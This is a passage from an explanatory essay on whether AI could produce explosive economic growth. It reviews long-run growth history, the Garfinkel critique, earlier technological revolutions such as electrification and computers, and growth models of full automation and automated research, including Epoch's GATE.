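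Roodman's main innovation was to build chance into the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that follows. He could then simulate thousands of alternative histories. In one, growth takes off before 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. The fit is good, with most of the real observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Starting from output in 2019, the median path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Like the margin on the 1960 forecast, that range holds only if the equation is right.

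Johansen and Sornette (2000) had earlier fitted a similar date of 2052, plus or minus ten years, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. This is only weak confirmation, because researchers in this field keep reusing the same few estimates of early population.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and that something the equation leaves out will eventually matter, not as a forecast that output will become infinite. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy explodes and then collapses.

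He also argues that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. Suppose an economy doubles its workers, machines, skills and technology, and output quadruples. If people reinvest the same share of this larger output, each input triples in the next round, and output rises ninefold. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. Roodman finds that steady growth nearly disappears once technology depends on investment, as the other inputs do.

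The model fits poorly in two periods. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the next two observations were also above the 90th. Growth in the nineteenth century seems to have been a real break from the earlier pattern. Since 1990, growth has been consistently slower than the model implies. A smooth path to infinity in 2047 would need growth of about 9 percent in 2026, roughly three times recent rates.

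### Garfinkel's critique

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) checked the sources behind these models and found "very little empirical support" for a long acceleration before the industrial revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all trace back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thought some newer archaeological datasets, which use radiocarbon dates to track population, were weak evidence against the theory, though he gave about a one in three chance that they were useless for this purpose.

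Garfinkel also worried about the fit because it depends heavily on the years since 1700, which would look much the same if growth had jumped once, around the industrial revolution. When he used only the population data up to 1700, his estimate of the exponent (the counterpart of Roodman's *B*) lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the early data can't rule out plain exponential growth. He also thinks Kremer overstates the role of invention, since farmers produced more partly by clearing land, acquiring draught animals and spreading crops that already existed.

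Roodman replied, in a comment on Garfinkel's essay, that much of the critique targets Kremer's version, in which *B* equals 1. Any value above zero also leads to infinity, only more slowly. His point is fair, and most of Garfinkel's range is above zero. The early data are too poor to decide between the two views.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different argument that growth must have sped up at some point. Population grew perhaps fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes. But he concedes that if the figure for AD 1 is badly wrong and population only doubled by 1700, the same calculation gives about 100-fold, which is much more plausible. He accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 may be worthless, and says that discarding them should make us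 less certain about both theories.

Garfinkel concludes that we have less reason to expect an explosion than the models suggest. He argues that the evidence is at least as consistent with growth having come in jumps, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it did.

### The slowdown and the demographic transition

Neither reading fits the past sixty years well. On De Long's figures, world output grew by about 5.2 percent a year in the 1960s and 3.2 percent a year in the 1980s, and it has not returned to the earlier rate for any long period since. If growth is supposed to speed up as the economy gets larger, we should measure this period in doublings of output rather than years. World output has doubled about three times since 1960, compared with fewer than two times between AD 1 and 1500, so the slowdown is substantial evidence against continued acceleration, even though it covers only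 sixty years of a twelve-thousand-year series.

The most likely cause is the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families that also made the 1960 forecast wrong. Average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures that Roodman cites. One explanation, which he takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that modern technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each.

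This breaks Kremer's loop, because extra output no longer produces extra people, and so no extra inventors. A fuller version of his model allows population growth to fall once incomes are high enough. Kremer also discusses a proposal by Charles Jones, in which each discovery makes the next one somewhat harder to find. Technology can then keep improving at a steady rate only while the population keeps growing, so progress would eventually slow if population growth ended. Countries can delay this slowdown by increasing the share of their people who work as researchers, but that share can't rise indefinitely.

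AI might repair the broken link, as Alexander suggests. Factories can turn output into computers much faster than parents can raise children, and income doesn't make computers want smaller families. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reports that growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very effectively for labour. (Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy.)

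The historical support for this reply depends on the earlier dispute. If Kremer is right, the loop ran for thousands of years and AI would restart it. If Garfinkel is right, the loop may never have been the main driver of growth, and the case for an AI-driven growth explosion has to rest on theory alone.

### Catch-up growth

Some countries have grown at 10 percent a year for long periods, including Japan after the Second World War and China more recently. These countries were well behind the technological frontier (the best methods in use anywhere), so they could copy what others had already worked out. Kremer makes the same point about Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology from other countries, not because it invented much of it. The rapid growth of Japan and China therefore doesn't show that AI could make every country grow that fast.

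Catch-up growth ends when a country reaches the frontier and has nothing left to copy. The world as a whole can't grow this way, because it has no richer economy to catch up with. A country with a tenth of the frontier's income per head would catch up in about 30 years if its income per head grew by 10 percent a year and the frontier's by 2 percent. After that, it would have to wait for new inventions. Japan's growth slowed in this way. In the United States, which has been at or near the frontier for most of the period, income per head has grown by an average of only 1.7 percent a year since 1820, according to Roodman.

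Catch-up growth is some evidence against a different worry, that a society couldn't build, train and reorganise fast enough. China, a very large country, grew by about 10 percent a year for decades. But it had working examples to follow, and 10 percent is only a third of the usual threshold for explosive growth.

### How often, and why?

History supports the claim that growth can move to a much higher rate and stay there. It has clearly happened once, with industry, and probably once before, with farming. The estimated chance of another change depends on whether one counts by years or by doublings of output. Two changes in 12,000 years would imply a chance of about 1 percent that another begins before 2100. Hanson's fit has two changes in about 26 doublings of output. At 3 percent growth, the world economy will double roughly three more times this century, which would put the chance at about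 one in five. People who expect growth to depend on the size of the economy will prefer the second figure, but with so few cases, neither figure deserves much weight.

Knowing what caused the earlier changes would help more than counting them. Kremer argues that the underlying cause was the number of people. The economic historian Robert Allen, as summarised by Garfinkel, gives a more specific explanation for England. Expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and England had unusually cheap coal to run them. Other historians put more weight on institutions or on the rise of science.

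If growth depended on the number of minds, millions of AI researchers could plausibly bring about another change of mode. If it depended instead on a rare combination of wages, fuel and institutions, adding researchers might do much less, and we would need to work out which other conditions were missing.

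## Can a technological revolution leave the growth rate unchanged?

A new technology can change how people live and work without changing how fast the economy grows. Between 1880 and 2020, Americans electrified their factories and homes, replaced horses with cars and put computers in nearly every office, while their income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Many people who expect modest growth from AI think it will be another such technology.

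### General-purpose technologies and paradigms

Electricity and computers are both general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, the economists who introduced the term in the 1990s, explained why such technologies are powerful but slow to take effect. A better electric motor makes it worthwhile to invent new machine tools, lifts and washing machines. Those inventions enlarge the market for motors, and the added sales pay for better motors. But motor makers and machine makers each depend on inventions the other hasn't made yet, so both tend to invest too little and too late.

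The techno-economic paradigm that Perez and Christopher Freeman described is broader, because it includes a cluster of related technologies, a cheap input they share (such as coal, steel, oil or microchips) and the way firms organise work around them. Perez counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each with its own paradigm.

Bodrožić and Adler (2022), in *Alternative Futures for the Digital Transformation*, summarise the phases that researchers in this tradition find in each revolution. During the installation phase, investors pour money into a few new industries, but the rest of the economy gains little because firms and governments still follow rules and habits that suited the old technology. The investment frenzy and uneven gains lead to a financial and social crisis, such as the crash of 1929. The crisis pushes firms and governments to reorganise, and the technology spreads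 widely in the deployment phase. Eventually its potential runs out. For mass production, Perez dates the start to Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913, the crisis to the 1930s and full deployment to the post-war boom of 1945 to 1971.

The evidence for these phases comes from historians' comparisons of a handful of cases, not from statistical models, and the phases vary in length, so the scheme is poor at predicting dates. It also describes how the gains from a technology spread, but not whether the whole economy will grow faster than it did under the previous paradigm.

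### Factories and the electric motor

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and the share took roughly another twenty years to reach half. In 1990, when people were puzzled by the long wait for results from computers, the economic historian Paul David used these figures in *The Dynamo and the Computer* to show that such a delay had happened before.

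A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a shaft running the length of the building. Belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The shaft had to turn whenever any machine was in use, and managers had to place the machines where the belts could reach them. When factory owners first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work went on much as before.

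The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build cheaper single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that this reorganisation took 40 years to develop and also required changes in how firms trained, hired and fired workers. Part of the delay made financial sense, because owners had little reason to tear down steam-powered factories that still ran well.

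The productivity gains from electrification came in the 1920s. TFP in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster between 1919 and 1929 than in the previous decade, and David estimated that electric motors could account for about half the difference. Manufacturing was roughly a quarter of the economy, so even the whole acceleration added only a little over one percentage point a year to national growth, for about ten years.

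### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the growth economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had been buying computers for years, but American output per hour had grown by only about 1.5 percent a year since the early 1970s, roughly half its earlier post-war rate.

Growth in output per hour then sped up, to 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, according to the economist Chad Syverson. The first gains came from the industries that made computers and chips, which were improving their products very quickly. Firms that used computers gained too, particularly in wholesale and retail, where large chains reorganised their supply and stock-keeping around computers.

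The surge then faded, and growth in output per hour fell to 1.3 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. The economist John Fernald found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that made computers or used them heavily. One likely reason is that firms had already made the most profitable changes. Smartphones spread to most of the population during these slow years.

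Ten years of growth at 2.8 percent instead of 1.5 percent leaves output per hour about 14 percent higher. So in both the 1920s and the years around 2000, a major technology raised annual growth by somewhat more than one percentage point for about a decade, and then growth fell back.

The wait between a new technology and its productivity gains seems to have become shorter. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam made its largest contribution to British productivity growth after 1850. The gains from electricity came about 40 years after the first power stations, and those from computers came about 25 years after the first microprocessor in 1971. An IMF article (2025) argues that the productivity gains from computers and communications were faster and larger than the early gains from steam, and that society has become better at using new technologies. If so, the gains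 from AI could arrive sooner than those from electricity did, though three cases with debatable starting dates are weak evidence.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation for these delays in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms have to invest in training, new processes and reorganised data before a general-purpose technology makes them more productive, and national accounts leave out most of that investment.

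Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm buys a new computer system and assigns ten of the workers to redesign its processes. Output drops to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though the ten workers are building something valuable. Three years later they finish and return to ordinary work, and the firm produces 115 units a year. Measured productivity is now 15 percent higher than at the start, which overstates the improvement because the statistics include the extra output but not all of the investment that produced it. On a graph, the dip and later rise look roughly like a J.

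For a whole economy, the relation is approximately:

measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − (*a* × growth of hidden investment) + (*b* × growth of hidden capital)

Hidden capital is what past hidden investment has built up, such as trained staff and better processes. The weight *a* is the value of hidden investment as a share of measured output, and *b* is the yearly return on hidden capital as a share of the same output. Early on, firms are rapidly increasing hidden investment but have little hidden capital to use, so measured growth is too low. Later, hidden investment levels off while hidden capital is still growing and earning a return, so measured growth is too high. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software would have put American TFP about 16 percent above its official level by the end of 2017.

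The theory is hard to test while a technology is new, because firms that are wasting their money also show a fall in productivity. The three economists used stock-market values to estimate hidden capital, reasoning that investors will pay more for a firm that has built up useful skills and processes. That helps, but investors also paid very high prices for internet companies just before the crash of 2000.

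The J-curve explains when gains appear in the statistics, but it gives no reason to expect growth to settle at a higher rate afterwards. According to Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson wrote in early 2026 that AI was moving from experimentation to "structural utility", which would put it on the rising part of the curve. He added that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend.

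### Why did growth stay near 2 percent?

Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, despite these inventions. This stability has two common explanations.

One explanation is that each new technology replaced another whose gains were shrinking. Electricity took over from steam, and computers took over from the internal combustion engine. Growth stayed steady on average because a successor usually arrived in time. If this is right, AI could raise growth for a while by arriving before the gains from earlier technologies have run out. A long gap between technologies might likewise explain a slow period such as 1973 to 1995.

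The other explanation starts from Jones's proposal that ideas get harder to find. If they do, an economy needs a series of great inventions merely to keep growing at 2 percent. Jones and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. On this view, growth would have slowed without electricity or computers, and an invention as important as either might only prevent the next slowdown. AI would raise the growth rate only if it increased research effort by more than enough to offset the rising difficulty.

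Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, provide some evidence that steady growth depended on new technology. They calculated what would have happened to American private business if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their historical rates. In an early draft, freezing automation in this way removed essentially all TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. They attribute this to machines improving much faster than people. In their March 2026 draft, the gap on individual tasks is at least 3 percentage points a year, so productivity on a task grows faster once it is automated. The numbers are preliminary, and the result fits both explanations, but it shows why a constant growth rate is poor evidence that electricity or computers achieved little.

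Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects bottlenecks to slow the acceleration. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he argues that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly while total growth rises only modestly in the medium term.

### Is AI part of the information revolution?

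In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) argues that AI is a revolutionary technology but not a technological revolution. By her definition, a revolution needs a cluster of connected innovations, usually with a cheap input and new infrastructure, and no single technology can provide that. AI runs on microprocessors and the internet, so she places it inside the revolution in information and communications technology that began in the 1970s. It may be that revolution's third leap, after the microprocessor and the internet.

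She compares it with earlier technologies that also arrived partway through a revolution:

| Revolution | Began in | Technology that arrived partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and railways | 1830s | Bessemer steel, in the 1860s |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1870s | Electricity, which depended on cheap steel |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1910s | Plastics and other synthetics, in the 1930s |
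| Information and communications | 1970s | AI |

Plastics are her closest parallel. They spread to every industry from textiles to construction, made many skills obsolete and destroyed the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. But they did all this within the existing system of mass production.

The weak point of this argument is that nearly every major technology depends on older ones, so AI's dependence on chips can't show that its effects will be limited. Perez also says that steel and electricity were forerunners of what came next, and that AI could likewise prepare the way for a sixth revolution, perhaps together with biotechnology and new materials. Which revolution AI belongs to matters little for growth, because the last three on her list changed American industry enormously without moving growth per person far from 2 percent for long.

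People who use Perez's scheme can disagree about where AI stands in it. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) applies her phases to the boom in data centres, which would make the present an installation period with a crisis still to come. In 2024, Perez wrote that the information revolution had already brought society to the threshold of a golden age, which the right public policy could begin.

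Bodrožić and Adler share her view that today's digital technologies are a new phase of the same revolution. They describe four possible outcomes (digital authoritarianism, oligarchy, localism and democracy), which depend on how firms organise work and on what governments do. Life would be very different in each of these futures, but growth could stay at 2 percent in any of them.

### AI as normal technology

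Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make a different case for continuity in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will affect the economy through the same slow process as earlier general-purpose technologies. Even so, Narayanan said in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the transformation might be on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions.

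In their account, developers first improve the underlying models, and companies turn the models into products. Early users then learn what the products are good for. Finally, organisations change their structure, and governments change the law where necessary. Each step has its own speed limit. The last step takes decades, and Narayanan said in July 2026 that it had not really started even in software engineering.

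Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) have studied software closely because, as they explain in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, it is the profession where AI capabilities are furthest along. Software engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and test, integrate and maintain it. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging made up only about a third of the work before AI. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, engineers would get through 1.5 times as much work.

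He also points to reliability. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks is much less useful if a firm can't predict which tasks it will fail.

Some of the evidence for slow adoption is weaker. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But it adds that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. In that case, a change to the product removed much of the barrier without anyone having to reorganise a workplace.

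The two men's 2025 guide concedes in a footnote that their whole thesis may be mistaken, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build better AI systems. In July 2026 Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and again gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any laboratory result could suddenly put everyone out of work, because products would have to go through clinical trials and regulation, and workplaces take time to change.

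Their argument is stronger on the speed of AI's effects than on the growth rate. Suppose AI eventually doubles output compared with what it would otherwise have been. That adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth if the change takes 40 years, and about 3.5 if it takes 20. Slow adoption therefore keeps growth near 2 percent only if the total gain is fairly small or takes much longer to arrive. The comparison with earlier technologies doesn't settle how large the gain will be, since electricity left growth near 2 percent but the first industrial revolution raised it permanently. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but it doesn't follow that AI belongs in the same class as past technologies.

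### What if AI can do without people?

Steam engines, electric motors and computers all needed people to work with them. When machines replaced muscle, workers moved into jobs that depended more on thinking. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what people would move into once machines can do the thinking as well.

Whether machines still need people affects growth because it is hard to increase the number of people. A firm can buy more machines, but if each one needs an operator, output depends on how many operators there are and how productive they become. AI systems and robots that could do every job would remove that limit, which no technology in the American record has done.

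The closest precedent for machines replacing people is engines replacing horses. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about 3 million in 1960, because engines could do nearly everything that horses did. Growth still stayed near 2 percent a year. But horses supplied only a small part of what the economy needed, and people still bred, drove and eventually replaced them. Pay for human work makes up more than half of national income, so replacing people would be a much larger change.

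Narayanan expects people to become more like crane operators, who leave the heavy lifting to a machine but stay in control of it. He notes that earlier programming tools raised productivity many times over, while employment in software grew by a factor of about 10,000. AI translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. These cases show that automating part of a job can increase demand for the rest. They are weak evidence about AI that could do the whole job, because in each case customers or employers still needed a person to do some of the work.

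Some people expect AI to replace nearly all human labour without a break from the present order. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places them in what it calls the replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect a recognisable economy in which people at least own capital and buy things.

People could also remain necessary because governments require them by law. Narayanan thinks a world in which AI systems own and run companies would already be dystopian, even if those systems did what people wanted, and he wants policy to prevent it. The need for human labour would then limit growth for as long as voters and governments were willing to give up the extra output.

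## How could AI make the whole economy grow faster?

AI could speed up growth by turning labour into something that firms can build. In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) describes land as the bottleneck of the farming era and human labour as the bottleneck of the industrial era. A bottleneck is an input that limits the whole economy because people can't expand it quickly. Korinek sees two ways that removing the limit on labour could raise growth. Self-reproducing machines would build more machines without more workers, and self-improving machines would do the research that makes machines better.

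### Why more machines are not enough today

In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, firms combine capital (machines, buildings and equipment) with labour:

output = technology × capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

Most estimates put the exponent α at about 0.35. At that value, doubling capital while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 27 percent, because the same workers are spread across twice as many machines. Economists call this diminishing returns.

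Suppose people save and invest 25 percent of output, capital is worth 3.5 years of output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. Investment adds 7.1 percent to the capital stock (25 divided by 3.5), so after wear the stock grows by 2.1 percent. Output grows more slowly than capital, so each year's investment adds a smaller percentage to the stock. If technology never improved, growth would stop when capital reached five years of output, because all saving would then go to replacing worn-out machines. By then, output would have risen by only 21 percent.

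Better technology prevents this by letting the same machines and workers produce more, which pays for more machines. So in Solow's model, income per head can keep growing only if people keep having new ideas.

### If machines could do every task

Now suppose machines can do everything that workers do. Doubling the number of machines also doubles the number of "workers", so output doubles too. Output is simply proportional to capital, and diminishing returns disappear. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models that they revised in 2025, interpret output per unit of capital in this case as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The growth rate is:

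growth = (saving rate × yearly output per unit of capital) − depreciation

With the numbers above, one unit of capital produces 0.29 units of output a year, and the economy grows by 2.1 percent a year. It could now grow for ever without new ideas, but only at about the rate rich economies already grow. Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth. The machines also have to pay for themselves quickly, or people have to save much more.

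| Yearly output per unit of capital | Time for capital to produce its own value | Growth if people save 25% | Growth if people save 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (today's ratio) | 3.5 years | 2% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | 5% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 15 months | 15% | 35% |
| 1.4 | 9 months | 30% | 65% |

Saving more can't by itself speed up growth enough to transform the economy. At today's ratio of output to capital, people would have to save 70 percent of what they produce for the economy to grow 15 percent a year, and more than they produce for it to grow 30 percent.

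Full automation would also change who saves, because nearly all income would go to the owners of machines instead of to workers. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on income from capital save more than people who live on wages. If those owners saved 40 percent of their income, growth at today's ratio would be about 6 percent. But saving could fall if retired people owned most of the capital and spent it, a case some economists have modelled.

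Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study the period before full automation, when machines are replacing workers but workers' savings still help pay for the machines. Automation that cuts wages too early could shrink the savings that fund it. They define "breakaway" as the point when savings from capital and artificial labour alone can finance further automation. Their result is theoretical, and they don't estimate when a real economy would reach that point.

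A fully automated economy also might not stay at 2 percent growth. If all output went to capital, each dollar of capital would earn about 24 cents a year after depreciation, compared with about 5 cents now. Many people would want to invest more at that return, though others might feel rich enough to save less.

### How cheap would a machine worker have to be?

Without people, the output of each unit of capital would depend mostly on the cost of replacing a worker. In a simple model that Trammell and Korinek describe, a firm should build a robot worker once the robot would earn at least as much as the same money spent on ordinary equipment. The United States has about $424,000 of capital per worker. If capital receives 30 percent of income, a machine that could do any job would be worth building if it cost less than roughly $1 million.

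Explosive growth requires a far lower price. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review they wrote at the research organisation Epoch AI, worked out how cheap a digital worker would have to be for the economy to grow by more than 30 percent a year. They assumed no improvement in technology and ignored depreciation, and found this condition:

cost per worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

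With a saving rate of 25 percent, growth could reach 30 percent only if a digital worker cost no more than about $21,000. At prices between $21,000 and $1 million, firms would find it profitable to replace all human workers, but growth would stay below 30 percent. In one model with 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, a digital worker who cost $150,000 would give growth of about 2.5 percent, and one who cost $15,000 would give about 33 percent.

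Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computer chips to match the human brain's computation would cost $15,000. They base this on chip prices and a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough for explosive growth.

That estimate depends on AI software being as efficient as the brain, and it covers chips and electricity but not a robot body. Epoch AI's later growth model, described in *GATE* (2025), assumes that the hardest tasks need about 30 times as much computing as Carlsmith's figure. At the model's chip price, the hardware for one such worker would cost about $1 million, and no saving rate would produce 30 percent growth until chips became much cheaper. They probably will, and the model's default settings allow the price of computing to fall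 by a factor of up to 100,000, so the disagreement is partly about timing.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly. GATE assumes that 30 percent do so each year, partly because processors in one American supercomputer lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Using that rate in Erdil and Besiroglu's model roughly halves the 33 percent figure.

### Better machines and limited land

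So far we have assumed that the machines stay the same. If they also improve, the growth rate itself rises every year. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Another example starts from today's ratio of output to capital, with a saving rate of 25 percent. If full automation arrived and machines then became 1 percent more productive each year, growth would take nearly a century to reach 15 percent. If they became 5 percent more productive each year, growth would reach 15 percent after about 15 years and 30 percent after about 29.

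Land and natural resources could slow this down, since people can't manufacture more of them. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which natural resources receive a fixed share of income. Growth then settles at a constant rate instead of rising without limit:

long-run growth = growth of technology ÷ resource share

The resource share is estimated to be below 5 percent. If it is 5 percent and technology improves by 1 percent a year, long-run growth with automation would be 20 percent a year. In today's economy, where labour is fixed as well as land, the same improvement in technology gives growth of only about 1.5 percent, so automation would multiply the growth rate by about 13.

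Growth could take a very long time to approach its long-run rate, however. With the same saving and depreciation as before, and starting from today's ratio of output to capital, growth in this model takes about a century to reach even 10 percent. Growth would rise much sooner if the first machines to replace workers were already cheap, or if technology improved faster than 1 percent a year. A forecast of 20 percent growth for the next few decades depends on at least one of those conditions being true.

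The calculation also assumes that the resource share stays small. If energy or minerals became so scarce that more machines couldn't make up for them, their share would rise, and growth would eventually depend on how fast people learned to use these resources better. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far enough away that growth could accelerate for a substantial period first.

### When machines do the research

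The improvements have to come from somewhere, and most economists who study the question think they come from research. The usual description is the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth of technology = *c* × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^φ

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is normally below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number doesn't double the rate of discovery. A positive φ means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The two exponents together determine how fast technology can grow in the long run:

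long-run growth of technology = (λ/φ) × growth of research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by Jones and his colleagues, implies that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the American economy. At that value, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year improves technology by about 1.3 percent a year. Once technology has doubled, keeping up the same pace takes about nine times as much research.

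The number of human researchers can't grow like that forever. If machines could do research, investment would replace births in Kremer's loop between people and ideas.

The loop speeds up only if it is strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the condition in a 2019 book chapter, which Trammell and Korinek summarise. Growth is faster than exponential if:

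λ/φ + α > 1

To see why, suppose everything that people can invest in doubles. Twice as much research eventually raises technology by about 25 percent (2^0.32), and twice as much capital raises output by a factor of 2^α. With α at today's 0.35, output rises by only about 60 percent, which is too little to fund another doubling at the same pace, so growth fades. If machines do all the work in production as well, α is 1 and output rises 2.5-fold, so each round of investment can fund a larger one. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that any α above 0.68 is enough for this to happen.

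This is why Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production from automating research. Automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, as long as machines can make more machines quickly enough. Automating research while people still do the rest of the work would have a less certain effect. With λ/φ at a third, it would raise the long-run growth of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, but growth would still fade if the population were constant.

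Growth could surge before it faded. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. The world has about that many human researchers, and the stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of technical progress in that time. If people could keep making chips that fast and used them all for research, research effort would grow 600-fold from its present level in a little under eight years. The virtual researchers might also work out how to automate production long before growth faded.

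The estimate of λ/φ may be too low for machines. As more people have gone into research, their average ability has probably fallen, which makes extra research look less productive than it is. Firms could avoid this decline by running many copies of the best AI researcher. Trammell and Korinek cite a study that corrects for the decline and gets a λ/φ of about 0.6. With α at 0.35, the two add up to 0.95, just short of the threshold, so automated research could nearly sustain an acceleration without any automation of production. The ratio appears to be higher still in computer chips and software, which is why some people expect feedback within AI research to come first.

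There are also reasons to doubt that AI would speed up growth. Some research can't be split up, because each experiment depends on the result of the one before, and a million researchers waiting for the same trial are no faster than a thousand. Growth would then approach a ceiling however many researchers there were. Researchers may also need information that only comes from making and using products, which accumulates no faster than the economy grows. AI could also weaken the incentive to invent, because a firm pays for research expecting to profit until a competitor does better. If AI produces better products every few weeks, each invention earns money for only a few weeks, and firms may spend less on research. In an appendix to their chapter, Aghion and his two co-authors give an example in which automating part of research lowers growth for this reason.

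MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments by raising the required increase in research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. But their result depends heavily on the form of the equation. In their alternative calculation, where research effort has rapidly shrinking effects, even a 10-million-fold increase in effort raises the growth of technology to only about 20 percent a year, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

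Erdil and Besiroglu consider the semi-endogenous model fairly strong evidence for explosive growth, because it explains both the acceleration of growth in the distant past and the steady growth of the last century. The evidence for that acceleration depends on the early data that Garfinkel criticised. They also admit that predicting explosive growth means applying the model's equations far outside the conditions in which they have been tested, and they put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even.

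### Automating some of the tasks

None of the results for full automation cover the transition to it. Aghion and his co-authors modeled that transition by dividing production into many tasks, all of them necessary. Machines can do some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. When machines take over another task, people move to the remaining ones, so each of those gets more workers and total output rises.

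In this model, output grows at a constant rate if firms automate a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year. With a typical estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, automating 0.8 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2 percent. Two centuries of automation are therefore compatible with constant growth. Growth can speed up when machines can do every task, or when firms automate tasks faster than they can build machines to do them, because adding capital can then raise output without being limited by human labor.

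### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI put many of these ideas into one simulation called GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. One part turns spending on chips and research into computing power. Another uses that computing power to calculate what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers there are to do them. A third combines those workers with people and ordinary capital to produce output, some of which pays for more AI.

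In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that, with the model's default settings, world output grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent. They were surprised that growth rose so much before full automation.

They then added three obstacles: AI developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, investors were unsure how much AI would be able to automate, and workers couldn't move to another task when they lost their old one. With all three in place, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

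Four assumptions do much of the work in these results.

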